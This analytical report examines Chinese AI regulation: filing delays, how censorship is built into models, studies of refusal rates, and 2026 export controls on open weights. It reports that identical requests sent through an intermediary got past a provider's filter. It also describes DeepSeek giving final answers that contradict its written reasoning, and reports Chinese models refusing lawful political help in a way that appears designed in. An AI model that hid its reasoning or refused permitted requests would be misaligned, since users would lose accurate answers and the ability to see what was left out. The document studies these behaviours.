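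The registry suggests that developers file once rather than for each new model. Qian found that it lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry called DeepSeek. The many models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (the company behind the Kimi chatbot) released in 2025 appear as three entries. A few developers filed updates separately on the older algorithm list in 2022 and 2023, but the practice faded.

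The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists only one changed filing. Chinese companies update their models much more often than that. In the week of 20 to 26 April 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Tencent and DeepSeek all released or updated models, according to iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026). If each update required a change of filing that the CAC then published, that week would have produced five entries.

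The written rules are harder to reconcile with this. Providers must report changes to their filed information, which according to Sabio includes the model's version and update procedures. Read literally, the rules therefore require providers to report every new version. Sabio also lists reassessment after a material update among providers' continuing duties.

Three explanations are possible. Companies may report updates that the CAC records but doesn't publish. They may describe their models so broadly in the first filing that the description still covers new versions. Or they may fail to report updates, and officials may tolerate it. In all three cases the new version reaches users without a second wait, because companies only have to report it. The publicly known exceptions involve new uses more than better models. Apple, for example, had to extend its filing to tablets and laptops.

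None of this rules out informal pressure. An official uneasy about a new model could ask a company to hold it back, and the request would not appear in the lists.

DeepSeek shows how an early filing helps later releases. Pi and colleagues point out that its first entry on the algorithm list appeared in June 2024, seven months before the R1 launch made it famous. The company had therefore been dealing with the CAC for at least half a year when R1 came out. That entry belongs to the lighter procedure and does not show when DeepSeek completed the heavier one, though Xinhua lists its service among those filed by the end of March 2025.

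### What a three-month wait does to a six-month cycle

Kapok, the invented company with its own chatbot, finishes a new model every six months. In this example, the authorities take three months to review a model. The effect on Kapok's users depends on whether every version needs a review and on what the engineers do during the review. The table shows when each version reaches the public, in months from the start of work on the first one.

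| Arrangement | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Every version reviewed after training; engineers stop and wait | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| Every version reviewed after training; engineers start on the next one | 9 | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| Only the first version reviewed, after training | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Every version reviewed during the last three months of training | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

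If its engineers stop work while they wait for approval, Kapok releases a third fewer models. No sensible company would stop work, though. Baidu, for example, kept improving its model while it waited for approval in 2023.

If Kapok's engineers keep working during the review, new models appear just as often, but each arrives three months late. Measured from completion, the newest public model would be three to nine months old, or six on average, instead of zero to six months old, or three on average. Kapok's Chinese users would have a model that was on average half a generation older than necessary, and a foreign competitor without a review would look more up to date by comparison.

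If only the first version needs a review, the delay is gone by the second release. This case fits the registry best.

Qian explains that a company must finish developing a model before submitting it. A first filing therefore cannot be reviewed during training, though that would remove the delay completely. Kapok can still write its question bank, clean its data and complete the algorithm filing during training, leaving only the testing and corrections for afterward. Sabio advises foreign companies to start on compliance at the design stage for this reason.

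### Chips and distillation

Chinese companies also have reasons unrelated to filing for releasing models late. In November 2026, Reuters attributed the delay of GLM-5.5, from the start-up Zhipu, and possibly of Moonshot's Kimi K4, to chips and limits on distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger model, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

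Limits on advanced chips are a problem for the whole industry. iResearch calls them hard to ignore and says companies are competing on efficient design and low cost because they cannot simply use more computing power. Almost all API prices for Chinese models also rose in April 2026, according to iResearch, and a shortage of computing power would have that effect.

It is impossible to tell from release dates alone whether a chip shortage or a slow regulator is delaying models. Suppose Kapok needs no review but has so few chips that each model takes nine months to train instead of six. Its models come out in months 9, 18, 27 and 36, the same months as in the second row of the table.

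What does distinguish them is where the model is late. A lack of chips holds up training, so the model is late for everyone: the Chinese public, business customers, users abroad and people who want to download it. The filing holds up only the public service in mainland China. If a company sells a finished model overseas for three months before its Chinese chatbot gets it, the filing is a reasonable suspect. If the model is late everywhere, the cause lies elsewhere. (A chip shortage can also blur this test, since a company with too few chips to serve hundreds of millions of people might launch in a smaller market first.)

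The filing requirement is unlikely to be delaying Zhipu and Moonshot, because both already have filed services. Unless the authorities have begun to require a new filing for each version, waiting for a filing number does not explain why the next GLM or Kimi model is late. Chips and distillation are the stronger explanation for companies like these. If a start-up has a finished model but no filing, the filing requirement is the stronger explanation for a delay, at least in the company's first few months.

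The April releases support the same conclusion. Five well-known companies released models within a week, while chips were scarce and more than two and a half years after the filing rules took effect. Neither the shortage nor the rules had stopped frequent updates, though both may have delayed the models or made them worse.

### What would settle the question

The registry studies describe the system but do not measure its effect on companies. Pi and colleagues say they do not assess its effectiveness, and Trivium and Qian count registry entries. Measuring the effect would require estimating what the same companies would have released without the rules. Economists usually do this by comparing similar companies that faced different waits.

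Beijing may have created such a comparison by accident. If its average wait really fell from four months to two while the wait in, say, Shanghai stayed the same, the gap between finishing a model and opening it to the public should have shrunk by about two months in Beijing and hardly at all in Shanghai. If the gap didn't shrink in Beijing, companies there must have been waiting for something other than the filing. The researcher would have to account for companies that moved to Beijing because it was faster, and for work that had merely shifted to the service stations. Companies keep the date they finished a model private, but the date they released it abroad or as a download would be a fair substitute.

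The CAC could answer most of the question by publishing the date of every application, including pending and withdrawn ones, and the dates on which officials sent comments and received corrections. These dates would show how long each application spent with the authorities and how long the company spent making corrections. The CAC would also need to record which version of a model officials tested.

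Outsiders may already be able to work out how long some applicants waited. The spreadsheet that Trivium China published gives a registration number and an approval date for each service. Many of the numbers end in what looks like another date, such as 20240116 for a model from Alibaba's logistics company. If those digits mark the day the authorities logged the application, anyone can calculate the waits of several hundred successful applicants. A dozen companies or their lawyers could confirm what the digits mean by comparing them with their own records.

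## How have the rules changed what companies release?

A developer that has already filed a chatbot can probably release new versions without another long wait, but each version must still answer political questions in ways officials accept. On some subjects that American models discuss freely, Chinese models refuse to answer, repeat the official position or get the facts wrong. Some of these limits remain in models downloaded abroad.

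### Four layers of control

Kapok, the invented company with its own model, can control its chatbot's answer at four points when a user asks what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989.

A company can filter the training data so that it contains little about the killings. Ge Chen, a law professor at Durham University, writes in a report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) that developers in China must exclude politically nonconforming material from the start.

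Some accounts will get through anyway, so Kapok also tunes the model on examples of sensitive questions and acceptable answers, teaching it to refuse or to recite the official position. DeepSeek's R1 mostly recites the official position. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 censored responses from R1, of which 97.3 per cent were stock answers favourable to China and 2.7 per cent were refusals.

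Keyword blocking stops a question before it reaches the model. Output checking is the last step, in which another program reads the finished answer and can withdraw it. Some services remove the whole exchange. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes prompts that made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic, after which the earlier conversation vanished from the user's history.

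| Layer | What the company does | Does it come with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes forbidden material before training | Yes, as gaps in what the model has learned |
| Tuning | Trains the model to refuse or to give the official position | Yes |
| Keyword blocking | Stops requests that contain listed terms | No, it runs on the company's servers |
| Output checking | Withdraws answers that break the rules | No, it runs on the company's servers |

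Pan and Xu quote the CAC's description of companies changing their data sources and content filters under pressure from a 2025 campaign in Beijing against the misuse of AI. According to this account, the start-up Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and wrote strict standards for collecting web pages. 360 and DeepInsight improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content. The CAC had an interest in making its campaign look effective, but its account is still unusually direct evidence that a regulator's demands changed the products.

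### What a download contains

DeepSeek's R1 was an early test of how much censorship is built into a model's released weights. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censored answers even when it ran on a private computer with no DeepSeek server involved, and they believe it was the first model to do so. They asked it 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and it censored every answer on 66 of those subjects.

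Other DeepSeek models censored much less. Naseh and colleagues gave the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored to V3, the general-purpose model behind R1, which censored 13.4 per cent of them. DeepSeek had also made six small models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on R1's answers. None of the six censored more than 0.3 per cent. Fortune (2025) ran one of them on a laptop, and the model answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, but not whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad.

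A foreign developer who builds on Chinese weights may therefore inherit a lot of censorship or almost none, which would explain why reports conflict. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers struggled to remove official guidance from Chinese models. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a second model, distilled from the first, that acknowledged the evidence.

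Server-side filters are easiest to see when the same model answers differently depending on how a customer reaches it. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models questions about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions to Kimi K2.6 as high risk, but Kimi answered all of them when Spörer sent the identical requests through an intermediary. Eight of the rejected questions concerned the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi, but six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

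An intermediary does not always avoid the filter, though. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) used one to ask Kimi K3 for social media posts based on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, each worded four ways. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 requests. Kimi reproduced the claim in 24 per cent of cases. The server-side filter accounts for a little over a third of the failures, and in the rest the model itself refused, softened the claim or otherwise failed to reproduce it.

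### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

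Some models answered but got the facts wrong. Pan and Xu found that about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. An error like that could come from censorship or simply from too little training text about Liu.

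Three of those four Chinese models date from 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of English requests the models refused.

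| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The activity was the same, so general caution can't explain the refusal.

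The Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise people and 32.6 per cent of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the purpose was to support the government. This closely matches the CAC's concern with "social mobilization".

The models also refused requests well beyond that concern, including 42 per cent of those that involved criticising a government but no organising. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, three models never declined, and these correctly labelled 95 per cent of the requests as non-mobilising. Developers may have tuned their models to be over-cautious because a forbidden answer is more likely to get a company into trouble than an unnecessary refusal.

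### Chinese prompts and English prompts

Most foreign tests use English, so they can misrepresent what Chinese users see. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how often models repeat Communist Party talking points. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model repeated about 26 per cent of them in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

Liu and colleagues found that models often deflected political requests in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Deflections made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and only 2 per cent in English, so counting refusals alone makes the difference between the languages harder to see. But the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was much smaller in Chinese than in English. Counting deflections as refusals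 did not fully remove this difference, so Chinese prompts don't produce more censorship on every measure.

Refusals also account for only a small part of the suppression in DeepSeek. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its API returned an error or an empty response on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. On many others, the model's final answer did not match its written reasoning, so a user who saw only the answer could not tell what it left out. These mismatches were especially common when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language.

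### How much of this comes from the rules?

Some of the slant comes from the training text that all developers use. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models answer more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports this pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which have never gone through China's filing process. State media make up part of the Chinese text online, and a model trained on that text absorbs their tone.

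The difference in refusals is harder to explain by training data. In Pan and Xu's tests, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages within each model, and it shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. But its academic origins might also explain why it refused less, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals.

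Companies under the same regulator also make different choices. Quelle and colleagues compared posts about uncontroversial claims with posts about claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash reproduced 96 per cent of the uncontroversial claims and 18 per cent of the critical ones, while Zhipu's GLM 5.2 reproduced 99 and 92 per cent. These tests were in English, and Zhipu may be stricter in Chinese or in its domestic app. Still, the rules evidently leave developers some freedom over what they build into models for customers abroad.

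### Do content rules make models worse?

The argument that the rules slow model releases dates from the system's first months. In late 2023, Qi argued in *AI in Chains* that censoring training data would make it less diverse, and that a model trained on it would perform worse. Qi also expected the paperwork to take engineers away from fixing bugs and building new versions. The argument is plausible, but Qi offered no measurements.

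Chinese models have since done well on non-political tests. Kimi K2.6 came third of 20 models in Spörer's finance test, with 83.5 per cent accuracy, above the human baseline of 82.8 per cent. That score uses answers from the unfiltered route, but counting the 20 blocked questions as wrong would have lowered it by less than one percentage point. Across all the Chinese models, filters left 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts, which an analyst covering Kweichow Moutai would notice but most others would not.

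CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored close to GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1 per cent against 91.8) and on a broad test of knowledge (89.3 against 89.8). On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, it scored 40.0 per cent against GPT-5's 73.5. If political filtering were holding the model back, it would probably lower the general knowledge score before the hacking score.

American models were still ahead overall in 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reports that CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as good as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Shortages of chips or money could easily produce a gap of that size, and in principle so could content rules. Chinese models' strong scores show that the rules have not kept companies from building good models, but not how good those models would have been without the rules.

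Naseh and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. With 30, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored 81.2 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 84.6 without the censored answers, but scored slightly higher on a science test and a second mathematics test. It also began censoring answers on other political subjects and more often skipped its written reasoning on ordinary science questions.

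Tuning a model to avoid a subject therefore seems to do little harm to its measured ability. Qi's argument was mostly about filtering training data, which this experiment did not test. Testing it would mean training two large models that differed only in whether the developer had removed the forbidden material. That would be very expensive, and a Chinese company would have little reason to publish the result.

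Mathematics and coding benchmarks also don't measure the most obvious harm to users. If a student asks about the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo and the model says he was a Japanese scientist, the product is worse for that student even if the model solves equations well.

### What compliance costs

In July 2024 the Financial Times, citing several people involved, reported that the CAC had required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to submit their models for review. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the report. Officials asked the models questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi, according to a summary by The Decoder.

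Companies rarely publish how much staff time this work takes, but the minimums in the national standard allow a rough estimate. Suppose Kapok's staff need five minutes to write each of the 2,000 required test questions, three minutes to judge each of 1,000 answers, and one minute to check each of 600 refusal tests and 4,000 items of training data. That comes to about 290 hours, or a little over seven weeks for one person. Each further round of tests on a retuned model would add about 60 hours.

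A company like Alibaba would barely notice that expense. It would burden a start-up with ten employees, though probably less than retuning the model and waiting for officials to respond. The estimate also leaves out the people who label training data. Chinese companies commonly outsource this work, and Qi pointed out that the draft standard would require the companies to train, assess and certify the labellers. Larger companies can spread such costs over many products, so the rules give them an advantage over small rivals.

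### Business customers, foreign customers and borrowed models

A company can avoid the filing by selling a model that only its customers' employees use. For example, Zhipu sold a model with eight Huawei chips for $250,000 a year, which the buyer ran on its own premises (Triolo and Schaefer, *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, 2024). Banks and government offices like this arrangement because their data stays on site.

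The filing rules probably did not push many companies towards selling to businesses. Businesses pay for software and most chatbot users do not, so developers in the United States also seek business customers, even though they have no filing to avoid. Baidu already had permission to serve the public in April 2024, when it reported that Ernie Bot had 200 million users and that 85,000 businesses had used its AI cloud platform, so it was serving both markets. The rules give the strongest push towards business customers to start-ups that have a finished model but little money and no filing number.

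Companies could also avoid the wait by launching abroad first, but Bit Wise raised this only as a possibility. Foreign customers don't necessarily get a less censored product. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, reported that Kimi K3 suggested changing the topic when asked about Xi and about 4 June 1989, but gave a detailed answer about Donald Trump (HRIC, 2026).

The clearest change in the market is the growth of applications that use another company's filed model. Registrations of these applications now slightly outnumber new filings. Regulators could have pushed companies much harder in this direction. Triolo and Schaefer report that a May 2024 draft standard dropped an earlier requirement to use only third-party models registered with the authorities. That requirement would in effect have banned services built on foreign models such as Llama, because their owners were unlikely to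 register them.

An application that calls a filed model also inherits its supplier's judgments about what is sensitive. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. If Ferry, the invented travel company, had built its assistant on that model, its customers would have received the same refusal. Ferry could complain to its supplier or switch suppliers, but it would need to complete a full filing to run its own model.

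## Can developers publish open weights without approval?

Until 16 October 2026, no published rule required Chinese developers to get official approval before putting a model's weights online. Since then, they have had to register the most advanced models with the Ministry of Commerce before releasing the weights. The CAC can delay a chatbot's public launch in China for months, but its authority over the release of weights has never been clear.

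### Is a file a service?

The Interim Measures apply to services for the mainland public, and a developer has a good argument that offering weights for download isn't such a service. The regulation requires providers to stop prohibited output, correct the model and report to the authorities, duties that presuppose the provider is running the system. A developer whose model runs on someone else's computer cannot see the questions or withdraw the answers. It could post a retrained version, but people would keep their copies of the old one. Article 2 also exempts research and development that involves no public service, and publishing weights is a common way to share research.

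There is also an argument that the rules cover open weights. The regulation applies to what reaches the public in China, wherever the server is, and Article 20 lets the CAC act against foreign services on that basis. Chinese developers commonly post weights on Alibaba's download site, ModelScope, as well as on the American site Hugging Face, so people in China with powerful enough computers can download and run the models. The definition of "provider" already includes a company that only sells an interface for others to build on, so an official could reasonably argue that it should also include a company that releases the whole model.

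The developer's argument is probably stronger, because a company that runs an open model on its own servers for the Chinese public needs a full filing of its own, even if it hasn't changed the model. So the CAC seems to regard each deployment as the service and whoever runs it as the provider. The publisher could still have a separate duty, but no known decision by the CAC or a court has imposed one.

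The CAC gives up little control within China by letting developers publish open weights without approval, because it can regulate an open model when someone there turns it into a product. It can't do this when people run the model privately or use it abroad.

### Three releases

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The company was already on the CAC's algorithm list, but neither that listing nor the more demanding filing is a review of weights for publication, and no public record shows that an official examined R1's weights before they went online. R1 gives official positions even when run on a private computer, so DeepSeek had evidently prepared it with Chinese rules in mind, but it could have done so without showing the weights to anyone in government.

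Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that officials began closed-door talks that month about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and that Zhipu was one of the companies involved. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the month the talks became public. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine 南风窗.

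There is no public record of an official review of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 or of Kimi K3 either. For Zhipu, this is weaker evidence that no review took place than it was for DeepSeek, because Zhipu was already meeting the commerce ministry and could have mentioned a forthcoming release and received an answer privately.

Claims that officials ordered several labs to hold back weights in the spring of 2026 are unproven. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) noted in July that regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could have access to it. This is true of downloads and foreign customers, but overstated for public chatbots, because the filing process already gives regulators much of that control. Any order to hold back weights that spring would therefore have been informal.

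Informal orders to withhold weights are possible. Officials were already preparing export rules in the first half of the year and consulting leading companies about them, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. But a lab may also keep its weights private because it wants to charge for the model, which could explain why Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed. Unreleased weights alone don't show that officials gave an order, so a claim that they did needs a document or a witness.

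### From private talks to a public draft

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on overseas access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks also covered the companies' unreleased models, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The commerce ministry led the talks. Gradient Flow describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, with nothing yet decided.

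Later that month, Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in a speech at a conference in Shanghai. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) notes that he also called for new laws and systems for monitoring risk, and says stronger controls on open models are still possible.

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, which covers an earlier revision, explains the catalogue's two tiers. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. They may export any other technology freely but must register the contract.

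| Subject | Proposed ban | Proposed restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", whatever their size |
| Scale and ability of a model | None | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ operations in training; at least 2 trillion parameters; a place in the global top ten |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels, such as planning tasks of 20 or more steps reliably |
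| Cyberattack | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted search for software vulnerabilities |

In Chinese data security law, "core data" is a more sensitive category than "important data". The table combines the commerce ministry's examples with details from 荣 and Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

The ranking test is the vaguest. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports Reuters' finding that the test refers to assessments of performance, use or efficiency but does not identify which rankings count. The test is also hard to apply to unreleased models, because a company can benchmark performance privately but cannot know how widely people will use a model before its release.

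荣 applies the thresholds to real models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below it but meets the third threshold because it ranks in the global top ten. The restriction would cover many of the models that China's best-known labs now make.

The export controls are much looser for open models. The ministries' Announcement No. 48 excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. For new open-source releases, the commerce ministry promised "automatic licences" and other conveniences in answers published the same day, so a company can basically export as soon as it reports the release. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between models that are already open and future releases.

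Whether the proposed controls cover a model therefore depends largely on when it was first published. They don't cover the open version of Kimi K3 because Moonshot had already released it. If Moonshot had first published the same file in November, it would have had to register the file beforehand.

### What registration involves

Licensing will begin only when the ministries adopt a final list. Until then, Announcement No. 48 requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance on a commerce ministry website. The requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and covers exports that were already under way.

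A company has to register in four situations:

- It transfers ownership of a technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses a technology in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or controller changes to a foreign one.
- The commerce ministry specifically tells it to register.

None of these mentions publishing weights. The second probably covers it, since an open licence gives everyone in the world permission to use the model. But the ministries seem to have had ordinary contracts in mind, because they ask for the export's recipient, destination country, purpose and value. A free download has no specific recipient, destination or purpose, and no price.

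Companies decide for themselves whether a technology falls under the requirement. The announcement describes no tests, waiting period or grounds for refusal, so on paper this is a duty to notify, much like the CAC's algorithm filing.

On 22 October 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese developer, had completed registration. In the English version that Stan quotes, the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds as if the state had granted permission. In the Chinese version, they went through the registration formalities and completed open-source release and licensing abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, so the report rests on 玉渊谭天, an account with close ties to the state.

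If the report is right, registration took the two companies at most six days, compared with an estimated two to five months for a first generative AI filing. They may have had an easier time than most, because officials had consulted leading companies beforehand and a quick success was useful publicity for a policy that people abroad were calling a ban.

MiniMax's registration covers some recently released models and some forthcoming ones, for both open release and overseas licensing, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). If one registration can cover future models, new versions need not wait for another registration. New versions of a filed chatbot apparently don't have to wait for a new filing either. It is unclear why MiniMax registered models it had already released. It may have been selling separate licences for them, or it may have registered them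 unnecessarily to avoid a dispute over whether it had to.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final list seems to have followed by early December, so the registration requirement still applies. Lawyers who took part in the consultation told 玉渊谭天 that companies now want clearer instructions on how the rules will work.

A notification requirement can become more demanding, as the CAC's filing did. Now that the commerce ministry has a registration process, it could start asking for test results before it accepts a registration, though nothing suggests that it has done so.

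### One model, three routes

Suppose Kapok, the invented company with a filed chatbot, finishes a new model in December 2026. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Kapok used no core or important data.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token:

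6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.44 × 10²⁵

That is about a seventh of the draft's compute limit, but Kapok's model is still a listed technology because it has more than two trillion parameters. Like this model, many Chinese models activate only a small part of the network for each token, so they are likely to reach the parameter limit long before the compute limit.

Kapok wants to put the model in its Chinese app, sell access to it abroad and publish the weights.

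| Route | Authority that could delay or stop it | What Kapok has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese app | The CAC and its provincial office | Report the change to its existing filing; a first chatbot would need a full filing before launch |
| Interface sold abroad, model running in China | None with a published approval step | Nothing under the filing or the proposed export rules |
| Interface sold abroad, model running abroad | The commerce ministry, once the list is final | Get a licence, which may be automatic on Kapok's own cloud |
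| Download | The commerce ministry | Register before publishing; later, get an automatic licence |

The CAC has the most power over the app. It can suspend the service, and an official could informally ask Kapok to wait even though the new version needs no new filing.

An overseas interface is the least restricted route, as long as the model stays on servers in China. The commerce ministry looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a customer in Brazil sends a question and gets an answer, the model stays in China, so the ministry does not count this as a technology export. It also does not count apps, websites or small versions of the model that run on a user's own device.

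But customers abroad get faster answers from a server nearby, and Kapok may not have enough chips at home to serve them. Copying the model to an overseas data centre moves the technology abroad. The ministry promises automatic licences for lower-risk cases such as a company's own cloud. Rented machines are a less clear case. Researchers at major Chinese labs have asked for guidance on whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes.

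To release the weights for download, Kapok registers with the commerce ministry and then posts the file. The CAC has no clear role, even though users in China can download the weights too. If Kapok had trained the model on important data, the restriction would apply whatever the model's size. If it had used core data, it could not publish the weights, because the draft would ban their export.

Kapok could therefore have three different release dates for one model. The order would also matter. The CAC can suspend the app and Kapok can switch off the interface, but neither they nor the commerce ministry can recall weights that people have already copied, so any control over open weights has to come before publication.

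### Why control weights, and why let them go?

The ministries and outside observers have given several reasons for the controls, and the exemption for open models fits some of them badly.

One possible reason for restricting exports of AI technology is to keep a technical lead. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the aim as preventing the outflow of core technologies, and quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan warning about foreigners "cherry-picking" them. That aim makes sense for chip design or secret training methods, but little sense for published weights, because a government trying to keep a model from competitors would be unlikely to promise an automatic licence to share it with all of them. American companies are also still ahead at the frontier, so China has less of a lead to protect in the most advanced models.

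The controls do more to keep companies and their know-how in China. 荣 traces them partly to Manus, an AI agent start-up that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. A similar sale would have to be registered in advance, because a transfer of ownership and a change to a foreign controller are two of the four situations that require registration. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that China prefers to keep research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad.

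The commerce ministry gives misuse as its first reason for the AI entries. It warns that hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against power networks, defence systems and government computers. Trivium China says that if a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills from the American company Anthropic, attackers in the United States without access to Mythos could use the Chinese model against China. They could also use it to attack other countries, and China would get some of the blame.

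An automatic licence doesn't stop criminals from downloading a published model. The ban on exporting technology for malicious code might do more, depending on how officials interpret it. The ministry's explanation doesn't make clear whether the ban covers only specialised attack tools or also general models that can write good malware.

玉渊谭天 defends openness on safety grounds. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for safety takes far fewer, so publishing the weights lets many more people check the model. This is true for ordinary flaws, and outside researchers have learned a great deal about R1 this way. The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities, because the weights are already public by the time an outsider finds one.

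Another suggested reason is bargaining with Washington. The draft appeared shortly after Xi's visit to the United States, when the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and warned that the United States might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The commerce ministry denies that the draft targets any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

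A ministry would deny this whether or not it was true, so the timetable is better evidence. Officials had been working on the draft since the first half of the year, so they did not create it in response to the autumn negotiations. They could still have timed its publication to influence Washington, and a list that the ministries can lengthen or shorten is useful in later talks.

But China also wants the world to use its models, and cutting off new releases could ruin its chance of achieving that. Trivium China calls the popularity of Chinese open models a once-in-a-generation chance to bring other countries onto Chinese AI technology, particularly while there are few cheap, open American alternatives.

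Even talk of controls can make customers wary of Chinese open models. In July Gradient Flow advised businesses that depend on one to keep a backup supplier and to stop assuming that every new release would come with weights. A stock analyst quoted by 财联社 said that many overseas customers had been holding back because of the legal risk, and expected the two completed registrations to reassure them. Such concerns may explain why officials described at length what the draft does not cover, and why state media were so quick to report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered.

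## Would Beijing use the filing system to hold back a dangerous model?

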